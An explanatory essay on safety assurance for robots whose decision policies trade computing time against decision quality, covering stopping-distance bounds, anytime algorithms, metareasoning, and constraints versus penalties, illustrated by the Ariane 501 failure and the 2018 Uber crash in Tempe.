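# Safety assurance for decision policies that trade computation for decision quality

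## Why the time a robot spends computing affects safety

An autonomous robot works in a repeating cycle. Its software estimates the surroundings from sensor measurements, a planner proposes an action, and a safety check tests whether that action is acceptable before the motors carry it out. A typical safety check is a collision check, which compares a proposed path with the obstacles the robot has detected. All this software shares a processor of limited speed, and the robot and the people and vehicles around it keep moving while the processor works.

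Designers therefore limit how much a robot computes. They leave out checks, substitute ones that need less computation, run them less often or stop the planner early. In a growing number of robots, a learned decision policy (a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next) makes these choices during operation. Safety assurance is the work of showing, by proof, testing or design, that a system's risk of accident stays acceptably low. Here it has to guard against computing too little, which can produce a missed hazard (an unsafe action that a check passes as safe), and against computing for so long that a correct answer arrives too late for the robot to brake.

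### How far a robot travels while it computes

Take a robot that drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 m/s². A vehicle that slows at a rate $b$ from a speed $v$ travels $v^2/2b$ before it stops, which here comes to 1 m. If the robot's sensor first picks up an obstacle 1.6 m ahead, 0.6 m is left over, and at 2 m/s the robot covers that in 0.3 seconds. Those 0.3 seconds are its computation budget, the time it may spend before it must act. (Strictly the budget is smaller, since camera exposure, data transfer and the lag of the brakes come out of the same 0.3 seconds.) Writing $d$ for the distance at which the robot sees the obstacle and $\tau$ for the time before the brakes bite, a stop without a collision requires

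$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d.$$

A robot that takes 0.5 seconds to compute its decision starts to brake 0.6 m from the obstacle and hits it at about 1.3 m/s. This can happen even if its perception was faultless and its decision to brake was correct.

The same inequality gives the highest speed that a computing delay permits. If the robot can see 1.6 m ahead, it can travel at about 2.5 m/s with an instant response, 2 m/s with a delay of 0.3 seconds, and 1.6 m/s with a delay of 0.6 seconds. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) applies this reasoning to drones and finds that computing time limits a drone's top speed, as its mechanics do. Reducing computing time can therefore let a robot move faster without becoming less safe, or make it safer at the same speed, provided that it still detects everything it detected before.

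Real designs add worse cases to the simple bound. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) starts from the greatest distance at which a detector never misses an obstacle, then subtracts the ground that the vehicle covers during computation; the stopping distance has to fit into what remains. A formula in *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X* (2022), a paper on a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, also lets the obstacle approach at a speed $V$ and the robot accelerate at a rate $A$ for the whole reaction time $\varepsilon$ before it brakes. If $u = v + A\varepsilon$ is the robot's speed when it starts to brake, the condition amounts to

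$$d > \frac{v+u}{2}\,\varepsilon + \frac{u^2}{2b} + V\left(\varepsilon + \frac{u}{b}\right).$$

The first two terms are the distances the robot travels before and during braking, and the last is the distance the obstacle travels in the same time. When $A$ and $V$ are zero, the formula reduces to the simple bound. If the obstacle approaches at 1 m/s and the robot accelerates at 1 m/s² during its 0.3 seconds of computing, the distance the robot must be able to see grows from 1.6 m to about 3.4 m.

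Slow computation can force a robot to move very slowly. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a robot that recognises unsafe places using a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text. Each answer takes about 3 seconds. The robot has a 4 m range, and its designers capped its speed at 0.35 m/s so that the model can complete three answers before the robot could reach an obstacle at the edge of that range.

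### Safe states, and states from which a robot can stay safe

The same robot is now driving across a landing towards the top of a staircase. Its safe set contains every state that breaks no safety limit, which here means every combination of position and speed in which all its wheels are on the landing. When the robot is half a metre from the edge and moving towards it at 2 m/s, all its wheels are still on the landing, so its state is in the safe set. But it needs a metre to stop from that speed, so it will go over the edge at about 1.4 m/s whatever its software now decides.

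An invariant set excludes such states. It is a part of the safe set that the robot, once inside, never leaves under a given controller, whatever allowed disturbances occur. For a controller that applies full brakes, and brakes that always deliver $b = 2$ m/s², it consists of the states in which the distance to the edge is at least $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is the robot's speed. As a robot that starts there brakes, its distance to the edge and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so it stops on the landing. Disturbances make the set smaller. If a polished floor can reduce the braking to 1.5 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 1.33 m to stop instead of 1 m. A computing delay of 0.3 seconds, during which the brakes are still off, adds 0.6 m.

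A check that tests only whether the robot is in the safe set will approve the robot's state half a metre from the stairs, when it is too late to brake. A check against the invariant set would have made the robot brake earlier, while it could still stop in time. The distance between the robot's state and the boundary of the invariant set also limits how long the robot can plan. It has seconds when it is five metres from the edge, and no time when it is on the boundary. One line of algebra gives the invariant set for a stopping robot, but the calculation is much harder for most vehicles.

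A robot's safety limit depends partly on which definition of safety is chosen. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses several. "Passive safety" requires that the robot never be moving when a collision happens, but it allows the robot to stop where an oncoming vehicle cannot avoid it. "Passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop, so it must keep a greater distance and has less time to compute.

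### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

Most textbook algorithms work poorly when the available time varies, because they return nothing until they finish. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, consider a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end. Longer analysis of the image makes a correct classification more likely. The time available depends on the speed of the belt and the number of objects on it, so a program tuned to one fixed running time will sometimes waste time and sometimes have no answer ready.

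Dean and Boddy addressed this with a class of programs they named anytime algorithms. Such a program can pause and resume with negligible overhead, it returns some answer whenever it has to stop, and its answers improve in a well-behaved way with running time. Route planning for a delivery robot is a standard example. The program starts with any tour of the addresses and keeps rearranging it to shorten it. If the robot has to leave early, it still has a valid tour, but one that is longer than necessary.

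Deciding how long to run an anytime algorithm requires its performance profile, a record or prediction of how its answer improves with running time. Dean and Boddy distinguish several shapes of profile. A conventional algorithm's profile is a step, with no value before the algorithm finishes and full value after. The most useful shape has diminishing returns, where each further moment of computing adds no more than the one before. If a robot has several upcoming events to prepare for, and every profile has that shape, a near-optimal schedule is simple to compute. The scheduler works backwards from the last event, giving each small slice of processor time to whichever later event would gain most from it, given the time already allotted. This result depends on assumptions that a safety engineer would want in writing: predicted events happen at the predicted time, responses to different events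 do not affect one another, and switching between computations takes no time.

*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder problem of a system built from several anytime algorithms. In a mobile robot, for example, the planner may use the output of the perception program, so giving perception too little time can result in a bad plan even if the planner has plenty of time.

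Performance profiles are of limited use in a safety argument, partly because they normally record average quality. If 99 runs in 100 return a clear path within 0.3 seconds and the remaining run returns a path through an obstacle, the average is still excellent. Also, Dean and Boddy's definition requires an answer to be available at any moment, but doesn't require that answer to be safe. Stopping early does no harm when the algorithm is planning a tour of addresses, but it might when a robot is searching for a path around a pedestrian.

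*Stop! Planner Time* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2024) also points out that quality curves from real planners rarely show smoothly diminishing returns. A motion planner may spend some time refining a route to the left of a pillar with little gain, then find a far better route to the right. A rule that stops planning when the curve goes flat would stop just before this jump in quality. The paper's method learns to predict the current plan's quality from the time spent, the planner's internal state and the problem's difficulty, because many planners that deal with uncertain outcomes cannot output the quality of their current plan.

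### Metareasoning and the value of computation

Metareasoning is deciding what to compute, and for how long, before acting. In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja reduce the classical version to a single repeated choice between acting on the current plan and thinking further in the hope of finding a better one.

Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, gave the choice a common currency. Horvitz divides the worth of a computation into the value of the action it leads to and the cost of the computing itself, such as the harm to a patient when a medical program delays a treatment. The net value of some further computation is the rise in the first minus the added cost. Four years later Russell and Wefald, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), developed a similar idea into a control rule. In the notation that Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in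 *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, use to explain it, the value of a computation $S$ is

$$V(S) = \Delta(S) - TC(|S|), \qquad \Delta(S) = U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the action the robot would take now, $\alpha_S$ is the action it would take after the computation, $U$ measures how good each action is, and $TC$ is the utility lost because the computation takes time $|S|$. The robot can't know a computation's result in advance, so it uses expected values. It keeps performing the computation with the highest expected value until no computation has a positive one, and then acts.

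Suppose a planner has found a route that takes 30 seconds to drive, and its performance profile predicts that another 0.1 seconds of computing will shorten the drive by 0.5 seconds. The value of that computing is the driving time saved minus the computing time, or 0.4 seconds, so the robot should go on computing. If the profile predicts that the next 0.1 seconds of computing will save only 0.05 seconds, the value is −0.05 seconds and the robot should start driving.

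The calculation is unmanageable in general, because the value of one computation depends on all those that might follow it. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of computation over the best possible continuation rather than a single step. Practical methods mostly look one step ahead, which Budd and colleagues note is optimal when returns diminish and the cost of computing does not fall. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) proves that optimal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than the underlying planning problem. It also explains that this result is of limited help, because the robot must then divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which is another metareasoning problem, and so on without end.

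Approximate stopping rules can still do well. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) trained several to stop motion planners and scored each by a weighted combination of path quality and computing time. On RRT*, a planner that grows a tree of random samples and keeps improving its best path, the best learned rule had a mean score of 0.670 at a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.575 for a fixed stopping time and 0.677 for an oracle. At a weight of 0.2, the learned rule's advantage was much smaller, with a score of 0.079 against 0.072 for the fixed time.

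The term $TC$ is still a problem because it equals the time spent computing, wherever the robot is. In the earlier example, the robot is 1.6 m from an obstacle, moving at 2 m/s, and has 0.3 seconds to compute. After those 0.3 seconds, the formula still assigns a value of +0.4 to computing for another tenth of a second, even though the robot would travel 0.2 m in that time and needs that distance to brake.

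Magnino, Marino and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Robot Metareasoning* that traditional metareasoning treats the world as frozen while the agent deliberates, and so needs a penalty on computing time that the designer picks. On a moving robot, the penalty comes from physics, since the state drifts away from the one the planner started with. Their criticism is fair to the formula as people usually apply it, but slightly unfair to Russell and Wefald, whose general definition lets the utility of an action depend on when the robot takes it. The frozen-world assumption enters when people make the formula usable by separating out a time penalty that depends only on how long the computation lasts. According to Schut and Wooldridge, this step requires that the best action stay the same as time passes. Near an obstacle, the best action changes from steering around it to braking, and after that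 no good action is left.

In 2015, Lin and colleagues dropped the assumption that the world stands still while an agent computes. In their model, an agent computes by choosing to do nothing for a moment, and the world keeps changing in the meantime, as gravity acts on a drone while it plans. More recent work still uses the assumption. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) trains a policy to choose between a fast learned reaction and a slower planner, with a penalty proportional to $k$ for a plan of $k$ steps, but the simulated world stands still while the planner runs. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to reach a goal quickly, but it means that the policy's training never includes a hazard that gets closer during planning.

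### Four ways to save computation

A robot can save computing time in four ways, and each harms safety in a different way. It can skip a safety check. It can approximate the check, for instance by testing a simple box around its body instead of the exact shape. It can run the check or the planner less often. Or it can stop an anytime planner before the planner has found its best answer.

A robot that skips a check misses every hazard the check would have caught. If it approximates the check instead, the effect on safety depends on the direction of the error. For example, a collision check might represent the robot's shape as a box. A box larger than the robot causes false alarms and detours, while a box that leaves out a protruding arm causes missed hazards, even though both may take the same time to compute.

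If a robot runs a check less often, each result is as accurate as before, but the robot relies on it for longer. If the robot looks for obstacles every half second, an obstacle may appear just after a look, which adds up to half a second to the delay $\tau$ in the stopping bound. At 2 m/s, the robot travels up to a metre in that time. Planning less often has a similar effect, because between plans the robot may carry out its planned actions without using new measurements to correct them, which is called open-loop execution. As Magnino and colleagues describe, committing to the current plan for longer gives the planner more time to compute a good next one, but the robot cannot react to anything new during that time.

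Stopping the planner early is harmless if every intermediate plan has already passed the safety check and the planner is only making the plan shorter or smoother, but dangerous if the planner is still removing collisions.

### Why the best average can still mean many accidents

A robot can use the value of computation to decide which checks to run, weighing the benefit of each check against the time it takes. Even if it penalizes accidents heavily, it can still skip checks that matter, as a small calculation shows.

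Suppose that one path in 10,000 is hazardous, so that a path has a probability of 0.0001 of ending in an accident. A safety check catches 99% of hazardous paths and costs 0.05 units of delay and energy. An accident costs 400 units. The expected benefit of the check is

$$0.0001 \times 0.99 \times 400 = 0.0396 \text{ units},$$

which is less than 0.05. The check has a value of −0.0104, and a policy that maximises expected value skips it every time. Over a million decisions the robot then carries out about 100 hazardous paths. With the check it would have carried out about one.

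The policy acted correctly by its own standard. It saved 50,000 units of computing and caused 99 extra accidents, which counted as a loss of 39,600 units, leaving a net gain of 10,400. Maximising expected value does limit the risk in each decision, since with correct probabilities this policy skips the check only where the chance of a hazard is below about 1 in 7,900. But that limit is a by-product of the values assigned to computing and accidents, and it applies to each decision separately. The number of accidents grows with the number of decisions, and nothing in the objective caps the total.

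Raising the penalty for accidents is the obvious fix, but the decision then depends on the robot's estimate of a very small probability. The policy in the example starts to run the check when the penalty exceeds about 505 units, and at 40,000 units it would run the check for any path with more than roughly a one-in-800,000 chance of a hazard. In the original example, the policy changes its choice if the probability is 0.000127 instead of 0.0001. Those two values would produce about 13 and 10 hazards in 100,000 recorded paths, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so a developer with that much data could not tell which choice was right even by the policy's own criterion. The estimate is also likely to be least accurate in unfamiliar places, where a check is most useful.

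### Penalties and constraints

The objective in this example penalizes accidents. The penalty makes skipping a check less attractive, but a large enough saving from skipping it can always outweigh the penalty. The weighted score in *Learning When to Quit* and the planning penalty in Labiosa and Hanna's work are similar, although they penalize computing time rather than accidents.

A constraint is a limit that the policy cannot override, however much it would gain. For example, a constraint could require that at most one in 100,000 of the paths the robot follows be hazardous. The rate is one in 10,000 without the check and about one in a million with it, so the check has to run whether the penalty for running it is 0.05 units or 5. A constraint can also directly limit the robot's actions. The controller in *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X* may steer and accelerate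 only if the robot can still stop before any visible obstacle and within the area it could see when it made the decision. Otherwise it must brake.

*Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) shows how a constraint can keep a robot safe when its planner has to stop early. The robot starts with a plan that it knows is safe and that includes room to brake. It then has a fixed time to find the next safe plan. If it finds one, it switches to the new plan, and if time runs out, it brakes within the old one. An unfinished search makes the robot lose progress but does not cause a collision, because the robot secures its fallback before it starts to compute.

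Mitsch and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their proofs with an earlier method that let users set a trade-off between safety and progress. They observe that such a method does not guarantee safety under all circumstances, and that their own guarantee holds only "as long as the robot fits to the model". A constraint removes the need to assign a penalty to accidents or estimate the probability of a rare event, but it relies on assumed bounds on how hard the brakes can work, how fast obstacles move, and how long the computer takes to react. If the floor is wet, or an overloaded processor takes 0.5 seconds instead of the assumed 0.3, the robot can satisfy its constraint and still collide.

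Constraints also reduce performance. In the skipped-check example, the constraint gives up the 10,400 units of profit, or about 105 units for each hazardous path it prevents. Too much caution can stop the robot altogether, since a robot that never moves satisfies every rule about moving. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove that their robot can reach its waypoints and get through intersections while obeying the safety rule. To deal with the assumed bounds, they turn the proofs into runtime monitors, which report when the running robot's behaviour no longer fits the model.

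## Ariane 501: error checks left out to spare the computer

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence because a number in its guidance software grew larger than the engineers had assumed it could. They had left out an error check that would have caught the number, to limit the load on a computer. They made this decision when they designed the software, so no program was choosing what to compute during the flight. The same type of guidance unit had flown on the earlier Ariane 4 without this failure.

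Flight 501 carried four research satellites for the European Space Agency (ESA). *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million, and a year's delay to the programme. ESA and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent Inquiry Board, chaired by Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the explosion back to the conversion of a single number.

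### Seven variables and four checks

The rocket carried an inertial reference system, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's own computer sent the results to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine.

The inertial unit's software had to convert some values from 64-bit floating-point numbers, which can hold very large values, to 16-bit signed integers, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. Converting a value outside that range causes an "Operand Error". Programmers can protect a conversion, for instance by testing the value first and substituting the largest permitted one if it is too big. But the computer must then run these extra instructions at every conversion.

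The project had set a maximum workload target of 80% for this computer. Spare capacity normally protects against late results, so the engineers had to weigh that safeguard against error checks. They analysed every operation that could raise an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but not the other three, which included horizontal bias (BH). Lions gives no figure for the processor time that three more checks would have taken. Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020), based on an interview with Board member Colin O'Halloran, also describes the omission as deliberate, but in its account the supplier first wrote the missing check and then removed it to reduce the load.

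### From one number to the loss of the rocket

BH came from an alignment function that is useful only before launch. While the rocket stands still, the function uses gravity and the Earth's rotation to work out which way is down and north. After lift-off its results are meaningless, because it treats the rocket's movement as sensor error. It still kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

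About 30 seconds after lift-off, BH exceeded the 16-bit limit in the backup inertial unit, and the unprotected conversion caused an Operand Error. The specification required the unit to respond to any such error by reporting a failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The backup unit therefore stopped. The active unit, which had identical hardware and software, stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.

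The main computer could not switch to the backup unit, which had already failed. The data from the active unit included a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. It calculated a large deviation from course that had not happened, and swivelled the nozzles to their limits to correct it. The rocket veered until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. Thirty-nine seconds after the ignition sequence began, aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed.

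The overflow itself did little harm, since it affected a number that nobody needed in flight. Lions writes that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", because the unit cannot recalculate the rocket's orientation after a shutdown. The designers had in mind random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once, so shutting down the faulty unit and using the other is sensible. But a design error is present in both units, so a backup with the same software gives no protection against it. Instead of shutting down, the inertial computers could have kept sending their best estimates.

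The shutdown rule also made it more dangerous to leave out a check, because an unprotected overflow anywhere in the unit's software, even in a function that was no longer needed, could lead to the loss of the rocket.

### An assumption about the trajectory

The engineers left three variables unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Checking for an error that cannot occur wastes processor time. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, defend the decision on these grounds. They argue that an engineer need not check for a condition he or she has proved impossible, and that the analysis of BH was right for Ariane 4.

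Its conclusion was correct for Ariane 4, whose trajectory keeps BH well below the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. But Ariane 5 accelerates harder at first, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that BH grows in proportion to horizontal velocity and reaches 10,000 on Ariane 4. That is less than a third of the limit, which most engineers would call a large margin. On Ariane 5, BH would pass the limit on its way to 50,000. The margin depended on Ariane 4's trajectory, so the decision to skip the check was justified only if the software would keep flying that trajectory.

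Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, calls the omission correct when the engineers decided on it and wrong once the requirements changed. This is a little generous, because Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and concluded that the designers had not fully understood which values BH might take if the alignment function ran after lift-off. The assumption held on Ariane 4, but there is no sign that anyone had proved it. The many successful Ariane 4 flights could not reveal this gap, because they all stayed within the range where the assumption was true.

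The alignment function was still running because of another requirement from the earlier rockets. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more, and the rocket could miss a short launch window. Keeping the function active for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode allowed a quick restart. Ariane launch crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

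The computer had too little time to spare for three checks, yet in flight it ran a function that did nothing useful. Switching that function off at lift-off would have saved all the time it used in flight and made the missing check on BH harmless.

Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, cites a paper by O'Halloran saying that engineers had rewritten the unit's software when they replaced mechanical gyroscopes with laser ones, and that the calculation that overflowed probably made sense only for the mechanical type. On this account, the project wrote new code to meet an old requirement. That counts against Jézéquel and Meyer's classification of the accident as an error in reusing a software module.

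### Why testing did not reveal the error

The inertial unit passed rigorous environmental tests, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the tests followed the specification. A laboratory cannot reproduce the accelerations of a launch, but engineers could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals. Lions concludes that such a test would have exposed the failure.

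Engineers also simulated many complete flights at a facility that contained much of the rocket's real equipment. The facility used software models in place of the two inertial units, and a model of a unit's output would not necessarily include the conversion that failed. The project had planned to use the real units but reversed that decision in 1992 because the units already counted as qualified, the facility could not generate precise enough test signals, and only a model could simulate a unit's failures. A further complication was that the units ran in 1-millisecond steps and the simulation in 6-millisecond steps.

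The Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid but thought the project should have given up some accuracy to test the whole system together. For the system tests, the project assumed that the equipment tests had already covered the inertial unit, but those tests were based on a specification that did not include the rocket's trajectory. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software in a simulation with the trajectory of flight 501 and reproduced the failure.

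### What the Board recommended

Several of the Board's 14 recommendations would make an omitted check harder to justify and easier to find, but none would abolish the workload target or require a check on every conversion. The Board asks the project to identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values of quantities, compare these assumptions with the restrictions on using the equipment, and verify the range of each variable. It also recommends including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. Reviewers should give justification documents the same attention as code, and should judge the substance of an argument instead of confirming that someone has carried out a verification.

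Other recommendations reduce the harm when an assumption is wrong. The Board said that no sensor should stop sending its best available data and that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". It also wanted engineers to presume software faulty until accepted methods show it to be correct, whereas the Ariane programme had done the opposite.

ESA acted on all of this before the second flight. De Dalmau and Gigou report in *Ariane-5* that engineers changed the system so that the alignment function was off during flight and errors no longer shut down the processor. If a processor did stop, the unit would hold its last valid values.

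### Le Lann's dissent

Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, accepts the Board's account of events but disagrees that "specification and design errors in the software" caused the failure. He argues that the programmers correctly implemented the specification they received, and that the fault lay in system engineering, the work of turning the requirements of a whole vehicle into complete specifications for its parts.

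Le Lann argues that someone responsible for the whole rocket has to supply the range of horizontal velocity, because it depends on the rocket's trajectory, which a programmer neither controls nor can be expected to guess. In a supporting thought experiment, a custom chip performs the same conversion with the same 16 bits of storage. The rocket would have crashed in the same way, and the Board would have had to call the cause a hardware design error.

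Le Lann also questions the workload target, asking "Why 80%?" Such a limit needs a proof of what it achieves, for example that every task meets its deadline in the worst case. Without such a proof, the engineers could not know whether three more checks would have endangered anything, and they may have given up protection to satisfy a rule of thumb.

Le Lann also suggests, less convincingly, that the main computers could have done the missing checks, which would have kept the inertial computers' workload below 80%. But the overflow happened inside the inertial units and shut both down. A check in the main computer might have rejected the diagnostic data, but the rocket would still have had no information about its orientation.

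Le Lann's later text, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, attributes the accident to a single cause, the failure to specify that alignment must stop at lift-off. On flights 502 and 503, the alignment function was switched off after lift-off, so repairs to its code could not have contributed to their results. Switching it off was therefore enough to prevent a repeat, but the running function was not the only cause. A check on BH would also have prevented the accident, as would a unit that kept working after an error. Ladkin points out that accidents usually have many necessary factors, and that removing any one of them prevents the accident.

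The two sides also disagree less than Le Lann suggests. The Board itself criticised the missing trajectory data, and ESA's press release on the Board's findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), attributed the failure to "shortcomings in the system approach concerning the software".

### Where to record the reason for a skipped check

If the failure was one of software practice, the assumption behind a skipped check should be recorded in the code. The Board found no justification in the code for the unprotected variables, and the volume of other documents hid the reasoning from outside reviewers. Jézéquel and Meyer propose writing a precondition into the program, which states what an input must satisfy, so that anyone who reuses the code can see its limits.

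Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts that this would have saved the rocket. Garlington, who worked on flight control software for military aircraft, points out that even if the supplier's reviewers had read the limit on BH, they would have had no Ariane 5 trajectory to compare it with. Jézéquel and Meyer's example precondition is also faulty. It tests a number that is already an integer, although the error occurred during conversion to an integer, and it sets no lower limit. Garlington trusts an integrated test more. Ladkin agrees that the accident began with a requirements error, but still wants the assumption stated explicitly in the program, where the people who examine the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) would have to look at it.

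On Le Lann's reading, the record must be written before the code. The rocket's main architect would specify the range of horizontal velocity on Ariane 5 and the conditions under which each function may run, and would revise both when the trajectory changed. But the architect may not know that a supplier has dropped a check that depends on that range.

A useful record therefore needs information from both the supplier and the architect. For BH, the supplier knew the limit of 32,767 and which conversion had no protection. The architect knew the trajectory, and could have found out that the function would run for 40 seconds of flight. Somebody also has to compare the two sets of information again whenever either changes, a step that Nuseibeh considers missing from the project's risk management. The reforms that de Dalmau and Gigou describe assign this job. Engineers had to register the flight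 conditions within which each piece of software works, and the company responsible for the whole rocket had to approve the software's specifications and verify how its use affected the rest of the system.

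## The 2018 Tempe crash: one second spent confirming a hazard

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to suppress braking for one second, partly to confirm that the danger was real. Unlike Ariane's engineers, who had left out a check to save time, Uber's engineers added one that ran when the car had the least time for it.

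The figures here come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which gives slightly different timings from the preliminary report. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added radars, cameras, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and its own driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road, with one employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

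### Four seconds of reclassification

The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
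| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It expected a vehicle, for example, to follow its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, which would have shown someone moving steadily across the road. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. It also didn't assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from a person's measured speed if it kept classifying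 them as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. By then, the car had covered about 85 of the 107 metres.

### What the extra second was for

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. An emergency triggered one second of "action suppression", during which the software did not carry out its planned braking. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The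 software did not alert the operator when the second began.

If the danger remained after the one-second delay, the software braked up to its limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

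At 43 mph a car travels about 19 m in a second. The Uber car was roughly 22 m from the pedestrian when the suppression began and 3.5 m away when it ended. By the stopping-distance formula, the deceleration needed to stop in time rose during that second from about 8.4 m/s² to about 46 m/s², five times what the tyres could deliver. The rule itself was flawed, because suppression began only when the necessary braking already exceeded the limit, and waiting increased it further. The software could therefore brake hard afterwards only if the hazard had moved away or the first estimate had been wrong.

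Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, because unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. In the 18 months before the accident, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving cars 25 times, though the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to sudden braking. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing the car's response may make technical sense in a system under development.

The choice between braking and waiting depends on how harmful each error is. Let $p$ be the probability that the hazard is real, $D$ the extra harm from braking a second late, and $F$ the harm from an unnecessary emergency stop. Braking at once is better when

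$$pD > (1-p)F.$$

If $D$ is 100 times $F$, the car should brake whenever the hazard has more than about a 1% chance of being real. If the obstacle is 80 m away, $D$ is close to zero and the car has time to check again. Uber's rule imposed the delay only in emergencies, when $D$ is largest.

### Whether earlier braking would have helped

The NTSB concludes that a design that prevented braking when a crash was unavoidable made the testing more dangerous, and that some of Uber's later changes could have affected the outcome. It does not conclude that the car would have missed the pedestrian without action suppression, and it does not estimate what the impact speed would have been.

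A rough calculation suggests that removing the suppression alone would have achieved little. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², longer than the time left. Braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, or to a little over 20 mph with the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it needs about 21 m to stop, so a full stop within the remaining 22 m was just possible in theory.

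The car lost far more time before the software registered an emergency. The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have stopped short of the pedestrian by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection. This estimate is cautious because it reserves 2.1 seconds for the stop, while a car at constant speed covers the stopping distance in about half that time. The software spent 4.4 seconds changing its classifications, and it could have slowed the car at any point in that time if its predictions had included a person crossing the road.

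### The factory brakes and the operator

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. It was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The simulated car began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the pedestrian in 17 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The manufacturer ran this simulation and assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before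 hitting it.

With the car's factory-installed automatic emergency braking off, the human operator was the main protection in an emergency. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The operator last looked down six seconds before impact, for about five seconds. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was this failure to monitor the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

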